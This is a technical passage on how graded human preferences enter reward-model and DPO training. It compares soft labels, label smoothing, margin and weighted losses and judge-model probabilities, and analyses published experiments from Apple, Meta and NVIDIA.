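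Apple calls the four numbers hyperparameters, meaning developers set them before training, and didn't derive them from votes. It requires only that stronger grades get higher values. It found that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss, but gives no figures. Apple's annotators also rated each response separately for instruction following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learned to predict these ratings as a second task. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), on the next generation of models, describes a similar combination of a preference loss and separate ratings.

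In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare soft labels with losses that learn their parameters from the data. They object that the soft-label probabilities are arbitrary, that developers have to retune them whenever the scale changes, and that no model of the annotator explains them. The first two objections apply to Apple's numbers. The third is too strong as a criticism of soft labels in general, because soft labels are correct under a certain condition.

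### Labels that are right on average

That condition is the one that Liu and colleagues relied on for their result about ties. Let Z be the label from a randomly chosen annotator, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" in favour of A. They assume that

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_A, y_B] = P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the share of the whole population that prefers A. The assumption lets any single annotator be far off, as long as the average label equals the share.

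Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

They also prove that such labels exist for any scale whose values lie on both sides of the share. Suppose the share s lies between two available labels, z₁ and z₂. Annotators then need to give the upper label with probability

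$$P(Z=z_2)=\frac{s-z_1}{z_2-z_1}$$

and the lower label otherwise. For a pair on which 80% of people prefer A, a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the 60% wins and 40% ties of the earlier example. Every other set of labels with the right average is a mixture of two-point sets like this one.

Real annotators choose words, so developers need a way to convert the words to numbers. Liu and colleagues propose defining the grades in the annotators' instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think the first response is better, and "slightly worse" that 25% do. Developers could then use 0.75 and 0.25 directly in the loss.

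### Why finer labels are less noisy

The slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − Z, so any random variation in the label Z directly affects the training updates. The table shows this variation for the pair in which 80% of people prefer one option, when annotators use only the two labels nearest to 0.8.

| Labels on the scale | Labels given | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
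| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | 0.8 every time | 0.8 | 0 |

All four scales give the same Δ with unlimited data, but with limited data, developers would need 16 binary labels on this pair to match the precision of one label from the five-level scale.

Anyone can turn a fine label into a binary one by tossing a weighted coin. A label of 0.75 becomes a 1 three times in four and a 0 otherwise. The toss adds noise but no information about the responses, so binary labels can't be better than the fine labels they came from. This general argument is the intuition behind the earlier result about fitting noise, which Liu and colleagues also prove for DPO.

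The guarantee is weaker between two graded scales. If people are evenly split, annotators using a three-level scale might all choose 0.5, while annotators using a five-level scale might choose 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half. Both sets of labels have the right average, but the five-level labels are noisier.

Liu and colleagues found in simulations that finer labels produced more accurate reward models. However, they generated these labels the same way as the ties, so the simulations could not test whether people's grades have the right average.

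### When annotators grade their own preference

In practice, Liu and colleagues' assumption is stricter than the usual one for binary labels, although they say it is not. If developers choose annotators at random and each one names the response they prefer, the average binary label automatically equals the population share. Graded labels have the right average only if the number assigned to each grade is also correct.

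Most instructions ask annotators which response they think is better, so their answers already reflect disagreement in the population. Adding a soft label counts that disagreement twice. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer A, and that everyone finds their favourite "slightly better".

| What annotators report | Labels for A | Average | Learned Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice, as a binary label | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.80 | 1.39 |
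| Own choice, with "slightly better" as 0.75 | 0.75 (80%), 0.25 (20%) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Estimate of the share | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.80 | 1.39 |

In the second row, the reward model would learn that 65% of people prefer A. Measuring p instead of choosing it doesn't solve the problem. If developers asked a second person about each graded pair, the two people would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Training with p = 0.68 would give an average label of 0.61 and a Δ of 0.44, which is even further from 1.39.

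To avoid double counting, annotators have to set aside their own taste. Someone who prefers poem B but expects most readers to prefer poem A would have to mark A as better. Liu and colleagues' proposed wording implies this, but an annotator could easily read it as "I prefer A, and I think 75% of people would agree with me". If everyone read it that way, the average label would again be 0.65.

Even annotators who understand the task may not be able to do it. The people at Galton's contest could all see the ox, and their errors fell on both sides of the true weight. Annotators can see the two responses but have to imagine other people's reactions. If they tend to overestimate how many people share their taste or knowledge, averaging more estimates won't remove the error. Developers could check for this by collecting estimates for a few hundred pairs, asking a separate random sample of people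 which response they prefer, and comparing the average estimate with the vote.

If annotators grade the size of the difference, the labels depart from the population share in another way. Nearly everyone prefers the answer without a spelling error, but a label of 0.75 gives that pair a target of 1.10 instead of 4.6 or more. This may be what developers want, since a small Δ suits a small improvement. But 0.75 is no longer a probability, and there is no basis in the statistical theory for choosing it. Apple's numbers would give a significant improvement a target of 2.94, which is 2.7 times the 1.10 for a slight one.

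Grades of size can even reverse a majority. Suppose 60% of readers find poem A "negligibly better" and 40% find poem B "significantly better". With Apple's probabilities, the average label for A is

$$0.6\times0.65+0.4\times0.05=0.41,$$

so the reward model learns to score B higher. Giving strong feelings more influence than weak ones is a defensible way to combine preferences, but it doesn't estimate how many people prefer A.

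### Label smoothing

Label smoothing closely resembles a graded soft label, but it uses the same target probability for every pair to which developers apply it. They choose a small number α and train on 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the target Δ is log 9, or 2.20, whether the grade is "significantly better" or "negligibly better". Smoothing stops Δ from growing without limit.

If soft labels do better than binary ones in an experiment, the benefit may therefore come only from smoothing. If Apple's four grades were equally common, their average p would be 0.80, and a fair test would compare the soft labels with a constant label of 0.80. Apple's comparison with the margin loss doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of the information in the grades.

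Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found that smoothing helps more on some pairs than on others. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the examples in a different order, and used each pair's average Δ to measure the strength of the preference. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the reward models tended to disagree with the label.

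They then asked GPT-4 to label held-out pairs. The last column of the table shows what the target Δ would be if developers used the rate of agreement with GPT-4 as p.

| Held-out pairs | Original label agrees with GPT-4 | Target Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with the highest average Δ | 95.6% | 3.08 |
| Pairs with an average Δ near zero | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| 500 with the lowest average Δ | 16.4% | −1.63 |

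The negative target in the last row means that the reward model should learn to score the rejected response higher. A soft label can therefore correct a probable error, while ordinary smoothing with a small α only reduces the error's effect. Reversing the labels on the weakest fifth of the training pairs improved the reward model. However, GPT-4's agreement is only a stand-in for human agreement, and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' mistakes.

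Smoothing also helped when Wang and colleagues trained only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. Without it, the training loss quickly fell towards zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Soft labels kept the training loss from reaching zero and made the reward model considerably more accurate. Most of these pairs were probably labelled correctly, so the benefit came from limiting Δ rather than from expressing doubt about the winner.

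### Probabilities from a language-model judge

Developers can also get a probability without asking people for grades. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Lambert reproduces a prompt that asks a model to compare two responses, write a short explanation, and end with A, B or C, where C means a tie. When the model reaches its verdict, developers can read the probabilities of all three letters instead of just taking the most likely one.

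Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C, a tie. Counting the tie as half a win gives A a soft label of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Leaving out C and rescaling gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. To offset position bias, developers can average the labels from both orders. If A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average is 0.6.

Writing an explanation first can also make the letter's probability misleading. Once the judge has written that A is more accurate and better organised, the next letter is almost certain to be A. Its probability may be 0.99 even if another explanation sampled from the same judge would have favoured B. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) shows that when a model reasons first, its preference probability must be averaged over all the reasoning it might have written. If seven of ten sampled explanations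 lead to A with probability 0.99 and three lead to B with probability 0.99, the estimated probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A single explanation would have given 0.99 or 0.01, but this estimate requires ten judgements instead of one.

Even a careful average gives the judge's own uncertainty, which may not match the share of people who prefer A. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) measured how often judges agreed with human labels, averaging over both orders of the responses. Llama 3.1 405B agreed on 72.8% of summary comparisons, 68.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.3% of harmlessness comparisons. A judge with that level of agreement on harmlessness would be far too confident if it reported 0.95 on most of those pairs. When the same model scored each response separately, agreement rose to 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6%, respectively.

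*IPO* (2025), which uses language models to classify preferences, found that larger models did consistently better than smaller ones, and that models trained to follow instructions beat their base versions. But a judge's probabilities can still be wrong even if it picks the right winner more often. Developers can check them by collecting the pairs to which the judge gave about 0.9 and measuring how often people agree with its choice. If the judge is overconfident, they can divide its log-odds by a constant before training. Dividing by 2 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.81.

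Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and variance when labels come from another model. The judge model's probability varies less than one person's vote, which helps when data are limited, but any systematic error in the judge remains no matter how many pairs it labels.

### Soft labels in DPO

DPO with the soft-label loss is called conservative DPO. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.75, the target of 1.10 means training should raise the log-probability of response A relative to B by 11, compared with the reference model. For p = 0.95, the figure is 29.

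*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects to what conservative DPO does near p = 0.5. If two responses are equally good, the paper argues, the model has no need to change, but the loss still pulls Δ towards zero. The proposed alternative, geometric DPO, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\Delta\big).$$

At p = 0.5 this is constant, so the pair has no effect on training. At p = 1 it is ordinary DPO. The table compares how strongly each method changes the gap when Δ = 2. Positive numbers mean the gap widens.

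| Method | p = 0.55 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, which ignores p | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.331 | −0.131 | 0.069 |
| Geometric DPO | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.128 |

Geometric DPO widens the gap Δ for every p above 0.5, however large Δ already is. It uses p to set how strongly training widens the gap, and it has no finite target for Δ. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to Δ on near-equal pairs that training does not adjust. The translation experiments on ties suggest that training Δ towards zero can be useful, because models trained without this often scored similar translations far apart.

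The paper's example is an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, where the reward rises steadily from the first action to the last. The 500,000 training examples cluster around two actions, one of which has a low reward. Conservative DPO fitted the preference data accurately, but the low-reward action was still the most likely one under the resulting policy. DPO and geometric DPO moved more probability to actions with high rewards.

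This is weak evidence against soft labels. The policy in the example is the data distribution multiplied by exp(r), which corresponds to β = 1, a strong penalty for moving away from the data. A smaller β would also shift the policy towards high rewards, without making the reward differences less accurate.

The more relevant experiments, with language models, used Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a planning task, with soft labels from Google's PaLM 2-L. The paper reports that geometric averaging consistently improved on the baselines, most clearly when many labels were between 0.7 and 0.9. Conservative DPO did worse on such data, and better accuracy at predicting preferences did not always lead to better text. Because a language model produced all the soft labels, the experiments don't show which method would work better with people's grades.

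Another option is to give up log-odds. A soft-label version of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimization minimises the squared distance from a target proportional to 2p − 1. Apple's four probabilities would give targets in the ratio 9 : 7 : 5 : 3, with equal steps between grades, and even p = 1 would have a finite target. The strongest grade's target would be 3 times the weakest one's, compared with 4.8 times under the Bradley-Terry loss, so the same four probabilities can imply quite different gaps between responses depending on the loss.

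## Grades as margins and as weights

A soft label changes the probability that the reward model should predict. Developers can also keep the binary label and use the grade to change how hard training pushes the two rewards apart. They give each grade a number m, often 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". They either subtract m from the difference between the rewards or multiply the loss by m.

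### Subtracting and multiplying

Subtracting m gives the margin loss, and multiplying by m gives the weighted loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad L_{\text{weighted}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The slope of −log σ(u) is −(1 − σ(u)). In the margin loss, u is Δ − m, which rises by 1 whenever Δ does, so

$$\frac{dL_{\text{margin}}}{d\Delta} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta-m)\big), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{weighted}}}{d\Delta} = -m\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

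The table shows the push on Δ for the two emails to Dana, a pair the annotator graded "much better". The push is the slope with its sign reversed, so a positive push widens the gap. The soft label is 0.95, Apple's value for its strongest grade.

| Loss | Δ = −3 | Δ = −1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
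| Weighted, m = 3 | 2.858 | 2.193 | 0.807 | 0.054 |
| Soft label, 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.681 | 0.219 | −0.032 |

At Δ = 1, the margin and the weight both roughly triple the binary push, but they differ on either side of that point. At Δ = −3, where the reward model strongly prefers the wrong email, the weighted push is nearly three times the margin's, because no margin can raise the push above 1. At Δ = 4, the margin's push is five times the weighted one. So a weight adds most of its extra push when correcting mistakes, while a margin adds most of its extra push when widening gaps that already favour the right response, which only the soft label ever narrows.

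A margin therefore acts like a weight that grows as the reward model improves. With m = 3, the margin's push is 1.3 times the binary push at Δ = −1, 3.3 times at Δ = 1 and 15 times at Δ = 4. The ratio approaches e³, or about 20, as Δ grows.

The hinge loss, an older loss equal to m − Δ when Δ is below m and zero otherwise, stops widening the score gap Δ once it reaches the margin m. The logistic version has no such stopping point. With m = 3, its gradient with respect to Δ still has magnitude 0.5 when Δ reaches 3, the same as the binary loss gives for two responses with equal scores.

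### When annotators disagree

With one label per pair, neither loss has a minimum at a finite Δ. Suppose instead that 80% of annotators prefer A, the rest prefer B, and all of them choose the same grade. The table shows the Δ that minimizes each loss.

| Grade | Binary loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, m = 1 | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| Better, m = 2 | 1.39 | 3.11 | 1.39 |
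| Much better, m = 3 | 1.39 | 4.10 | 1.39 |

The weight multiplies the push from both groups equally, so they still balance at log 4. With enough labels, weighting therefore doesn't make Δ larger for a pair that everyone grades more strongly. Weighting does affect which pairs the reward model fits best when it can't fit all of them. This addresses the problem Whitfill and Slocum raised, that training gives a spelling correction the same priority as a medical one.

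The margin makes Δ larger, but σ(Δ) no longer gives the share of annotators who prefer A. If the true share is 80%, a Δ of 4.10 implies a share of 98%. With β = 0.5, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of A over B by about 3,600 instead of 16.

If the majority and minority choose different grades, weighting can reverse the majority's preference, as a soft label can. Suppose 60% of readers find poem A "slightly better" and 40% find poem B "much better". The weighted loss is minimised when A's score minus B's is log(0.6/1.2) = −0.69, which favours B. The margin loss is minimised at a difference of 0.40, almost the same as 0.41 for the binary loss. Under the margin loss, the gradient from each reader's judgement has a magnitude below 1, however strong the grade, which limits how far a minority with strong feelings can outweigh the rest.

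### What a margin assumes about the annotator

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) gives the margin loss a statistical meaning. It assumes that each response's reward includes random noise of a kind that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Then σ(Δ) is the probability that A's noisy reward exceeds B's, and σ(Δ − m) is the probability that it does so by more than m. Training with a margin of 3 for "much better" treats that grade as a report that the annotator perceived a gap of more than 3.

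An annotator chooses only one grade, but the margin loss treats the grades as overlapping. If "slightly better" means a perceived gap of more than 1 and "much better" a gap of more than 3, every pair that qualifies for "much better" also qualifies for "slightly better". At Δ = 4, the formula gives probabilities of 0.95 for "slightly better", 0.88 for "better" and 0.73 for "much better", which add up to far more than 1. An annotator who chooses "slightly better" also indicates that the gap was not large, but the margin loss doesn't use this information. Losses with learned thresholds use both the lower and upper limits on the gap.

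### Llama 2's margins

Meta introduced the margin loss to this field with Llama 2. For the helpfulness reward model, Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

They compared both with a model trained without margins. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out helpfulness pairs.

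| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Margins helped most on the strongest grade. The large margins did slightly better than the small ones on the three stronger grades but worse on the weakest, which has a margin of 0 in both sets. Pairs with that grade get the ordinary binary loss, so any harm to them must come indirectly, from the effect of other pairs on the model. At Δ = 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has a magnitude of 0.95 for a pair with a margin of 3 and 0.5 for a pair with no margin. Early in training, the margins therefore work partly by giving strong grades more weight.

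All of these gains are small. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches, for a test set of at most 14,000 pairs. If two equally good models gave different answers on a tenth of those pairs, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. An overall gain of 0.5 points isn't much larger than that, and variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the final model. If so, the gain of 1.3 to 1.6 points on the strongest grade would be the important one.

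Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a margin serves its main purpose, which is to make the reward difference larger when one response is much better. A more direct test would compare how closely Δ follows the grades on held-out pairs for models trained with and without margins. Touvron and colleagues found that the scores of their final reward models rose with people's ratings of response quality on a seven-point scale, but they don't report the same check for a model trained without margins.

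Touvron and colleagues found that margins moved the scores of test responses towards the extremes and split them into two groups, and that large margins did this more strongly. They warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can be sensitive to such changes. If margins stretched every difference by the same factor, developers could compensate by raising β. A split into two groups is harder to undo, because it can exaggerate the gap between a fairly good response and a fairly bad one while leaving little difference within each group.

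This mattered less for the early versions of Llama 2's chat model. Through the fourth version, Meta sampled several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one, a choice that depends only on the order of the scores. Meta then added PPO.

### Why Llama 3 has no margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta removed the margin because it saw diminishing improvements after scaling up the data, but gives no figures. One plausible explanation is that a larger dataset has more comparisons between similar responses, and the binary labels on these already show which differences are large. For example, if responses with a dangerous mistake lose nearly every comparison, the reward model learns a large Δ for that mistake without any grades.

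Two other changes made the margin less useful. Training used only the two strongest grades, so Llama 2's large margins would have been 3 for some pairs and 2 for the rest. Meta would also have had to invent a margin for comparisons with an edited response, because annotators graded the original pair.

Some descriptions of reward modelling keep the margin but drop the grades. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a constant margin for all pairs as a common extension of the loss. A constant margin contains no information about which pairs have large differences, but it still pushes the two scores in a pair further apart. Any experiment with graded margins should therefore include a constant one for comparison, which Meta's did not.

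### Margins and weights on the same data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the binary, margin and weighted losses by training 70-billion-parameter reward models on identical data. They used 1, 2 and 3 as both the margins and the weights. They introduced the weighted loss, which they call Scaled Bradley-Terry, and liken it to sampling strongly graded pairs more often.

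They trained models with each loss from two starting points, an ordinary language model and a rating model they had already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The table gives scores on RewardBench, whose overall score is the average of its four category scores.

| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Binary | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
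| Language model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Rating model | None (before further training) | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Rating model | Binary | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Rating model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Rating model | Weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted loss performed best from both starting points and was the only loss that improved on the rating model. Margins made no overall difference when training started from the language model, but added 0.3 points over the binary loss when it started from the rating model. Margins may suit the rating model better because its scores are already on a scale from 0 to 4, where a gap of 1 to 3 is normal.

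Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing losses. At Δ = 1 and m = 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94, even though the reward model ranks the pair correctly. They suggest that such a high loss could lead training away from correct predictions. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, not its value, and the slopes at that point are nearly equal in size, at 0.881 and 0.807. Both losses push the model to widen the gap in the right direction. A margin can only damage correct predictions indirectly, when an update on one pair shifts the scores of others.

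Their other explanation is more convincing. Annotators make more mistakes on pairs with small differences, and a weighted loss gives those pairs less influence. This could explain why weighting gained 3.2 and 2.8 points over the binary loss in Chat-Hard, which compares good responses with great ones. If the benefit came only from attention to large differences, Chat-Hard is where we would least expect it. The weights may therefore work because grades indicate how reliable a label is, rather than how much better the winner is.

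### How much single runs can show

Each score in the table comes from a single selected model. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and saved the model every ten steps. They then tested the last saved model and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Each loss therefore had about a dozen chances to get a lucky result on the benchmark itself. This doesn't favour any particular loss, but it makes small differences harder to trust.

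A near-repeat of the best run gives a rough idea of the noise. After submitting the paper, Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of their prompts (0.42% of the total) shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt. When they removed these prompts and trained again, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. If such a small change can move the score by 0.4, the 0.3 difference between the margin and binary losses is no evidence that either is better, and the 0.7 difference between weighting and margins is weak evidence for weighting. Weighting's 1.2-point lead when training started from the language model is harder to dismiss.

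Even there, much of the lead comes from Safety, where the binary model scored 90.5 and the other two scored 93.2 and 94.6. NVIDIA had excluded unsafe content from the data, so the grades probably taught the models little about safety. Averaging only the other three categories gives 91.9 for the binary loss, 90.4 for margins and 92.4 for weighting, which reduces weighting's lead over the binary loss to 0.5.

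If the three losses were equally good, the weighted one would still come first from both starting points one time in nine. The results are a reason to try weighting before margins, but ranking the losses would take several runs of each with different random seeds. Each run takes about eight hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so five seeds for each loss would have taken roughly 120 hours.

### Margins and weights in DPO

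DPO can use either loss, with its own Δ in place of the reward difference. Wang and colleagues trained three versions and tested them on Arena-Hard, MT Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. In MT Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length. The ranges are one standard error for AlpacaEval 2.0 and a 95% confidence interval for Arena-Hard.

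| Loss | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 8.66 | 40.4 ± 1.7 | 52.8 (50.1 to 55.5) | 0.01 |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 ± 1.7 | 52.6 (49.9 to 55.4) | 0.001 |
| Weighted | 8.74 | 41.0 ± 1.7 | 52.9 (50.5 to 56.0) | 0.001 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weighted version performs best, but the differences between versions on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are far smaller than the error ranges. The MT Bench scores have no error range, and Wang and colleagues also used them to choose which saved models to report.

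The values of β make the comparison even less informative about margins. With β = 0.001, the relative log-probability of the two responses would have to change by 3,000 to reach a margin of 3. A more realistic change of 100 gives a Δ of only 0.1, so the push stays close to its value at Δ = 0, which is 0.73 for "slightly better", 0.88 for "better" and 0.95 for "much better". At this β, the margins act as mild weights in the ratio 1 : 1.2 : 1.3.

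The choice of training method mattered far more than the choice of loss. NVIDIA trained a model with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward model trained with weights, and it scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard. There was no matching run with a binary or margin reward model, so it is still an open question whether weighting improves the model people use.

Amini and colleagues found clearer benefits from margins in DPO, which they call offsets. They set

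$$m=\alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_A)-\text{score}(y_B)\big),$$

where f is an increasing function and α controls the strength. With α = 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

One experiment trained many versions of GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using scores from a sentiment classifier. Each version was measured by its average score and by how far it had moved from the original model. A version is on the Pareto front if no other version has both a higher score and a smaller move. Every version on the front was trained with offsets when there were 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and two thirds were when there were 7,500. In a similar experiment on avoiding toxic text, offsets were used in 100% of the versions on the front with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and in 57% with 10,000.

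These experiments support using margins when the score differences are accurate, since the classifier that set the offsets also judged the results. A person's "slightly better" is much less precise. Amini and colleagues also trained a summarisation model with offsets based on people's ratings of each summary. On average, its summaries beat human-written ones more often than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. This is closer to the usual situation, though people rated summaries individually instead of grading comparisons.

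### Margins from ratings and from other models

Many datasets have no grades, so developers derive margins from other data. Lambert gives the example of subtracting the rejected response's rating from the chosen response's rating. If annotators rated the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 3.

NVIDIA's data allow a partial test of this idea with weights. Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and trained the rating model on them with the weighted loss. The model scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 for the graded comparisons. But it had already learned from the same ratings, so the converted pairs contained little new information.

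In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade pairs from Anthropic's data on a four-level scale much like Llama 2's. Training with margins based on these grades raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set. They also point out that the better reward models have a wider spread of reward differences. But margins widen the spread whether or not the model has learned anything, so this is poor evidence that margins work.

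Their second method needs no grades. It takes the average Δ of the pairs in each training batch and uses it as the margin for every pair below the average. If the average is 1.5, a pair at Δ = 1 gets a push of 0.62 instead of 0.27, and a pair at Δ = −1 gets 0.92 instead of 0.73. A pair at Δ = 2 keeps the ordinary push of 0.12. The margin rises as training raises the average. Qin and colleagues report that this improves accuracy, but the method pushes hardest on pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label, and many of those labels may be wrong.

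*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* does the opposite, setting each pair's margin to its average Δ across the ten reward models that Wang and colleagues had trained. The margin was 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give a singer's home address and the other gave one, and 0.003 for two almost identical questions about a running routine. One probably mislabelled pair had an average of −5.86. With that as the margin, the push at Δ = 0 is only 0.003, so the pair has almost no effect until the reward model strongly favours the rejected response.

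Wang and colleagues conclude that such margins almost always help. Their printed formula, presumably because of a misprint, closes a bracket too early and puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, margins alone helped only slightly, because the reward differences were already large. Combining margins with soft labels worked particularly well.

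The reward model trained with margins alone overfitted to wrong labels much as the ordinary one did, even though negative margins should protect against this. When Wang and colleagues used each of these two models for PPO without the usual penalty, the language model moved away from its starting point quickly and erratically late in training. Training was steadier with reward models trained on corrected or softened labels. The averages from the ten models seem more useful for finding bad labels than for setting margins.

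Margins of this kind also add no new information from people. The ten reward models were trained on the same binary labels as the final one, so their average Δ is a more reliable summary of those labels than a single model's Δ would be. It can't show that an annotator considered one mistake trivial and another dangerous if the responses containing them lost every comparison.

### Strong verdicts as several wins

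Weights also appear in evaluation. Arena-Hard fits a Bradley-Terry model to its judge's verdicts to rank language models, and it counts a "significantly better" verdict as several wins. This is the weighted loss with one score per model instead of one per response.

Suppose a model faces a baseline in 100 comparisons and a strong verdict counts as three wins.

| Verdict | Comparisons | Weighted count |
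|---|---|---|
| Model significantly better | 5 | 15 |
| Model slightly better | 50 | 50 |
| Baseline slightly better | 25 | 25 |
| Baseline significantly better | 20 | 60 |

The model wins 55% of the comparisons but only 65 of the 150 weighted wins, or 43%. Whether it ranks above or below the baseline depends on the weight. Ranking it below may be right if a significant loss means a broken program and a slight win means tidier formatting.

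A verdict that counts as three wins is still only one independent observation. If developers treated the 150 weighted wins as separate comparisons, they would calculate a standard error of 4.0 points for the 43%. Treating the 100 verdicts as the observations gives 5.5. Resampling whole verdicts, with their weights attached, avoids this mistake.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper that introduced Arena-Hard, reports 98.6% agreement with the rankings from Chatbot Arena. That figure supports the benchmark as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, which could be measured by scoring the same verdicts with every weight set to one. Chatbot Arena votes also don't record how strong a preference is, so they can't show whether the benchmark treats large differences correctly.

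### Choosing the numbers

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are simple, but none of these experiments derives them from what annotators mean by the grades. How much the choice of numbers matters depends on the loss.

For weights, mainly the ratios matter. NVIDIA trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying all the weights by the same constant has almost no effect. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 are practically the same as 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The same two sets of numbers would differ as margins, because a margin is an amount of Δ. Llama 2 gives its weakest grade a margin of 0, which leaves those pairs with the ordinary binary loss, while a weight of 0 would remove them from training.

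If grades measure the size of a preference, the weight should reflect how much it matters to get each pair right. NVIDIA's data give some support for weighting strong preferences about three times as much as slight ones, because helpfulness ratings typically differed by at least three times as much for strong preferences. But the rating scale is itself ordinal, and few people would consider three spelling errors as bad as one piece of dangerous medical advice.

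If grades measure how reliable a label is, the standard weight for each label is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the known probability that the label is right. When several independent labels are available for one pair, these weights identify the better response most often. The accuracy of Meta's reward model without margins can serve as a rough stand-in for q. It is 79.1%, 66.9% and 59.8% on Meta's three strongest grades, which gives weights of 1.33, 0.70 and 0.40, or about 3.4 : 1.8 : 1. This ratio is close to 3 : 2 : 1, although the reward model's own errors affect the accuracies and Meta defines its grades differently from NVIDIA.

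No similar argument supports using 3, 2 and 1 as margins. They are close to the reward differences of 2.94, 1.73 and 1.10 implied by Apple's top three soft labels, but Apple chose those probabilities by hand too. Soft-label training also stops increasing the reward difference once it reaches those values, while margin training keeps increasing it.

Developers can test whether the grades contribute anything by randomly reassigning the same margins or weights among the pairs and training again. If the shuffled version does as well as the original, the gain came from stretching the scores or from uneven weighting in general. Neither Meta nor NVIDIA reports this test, which would take no more compute than one of the runs they compared.

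## Grades as intervals with learned thresholds

A margin sets only a lower limit on the gap a grade represents. A threshold model adds an upper limit and can learn both limits from the data.

### The ordered logit model

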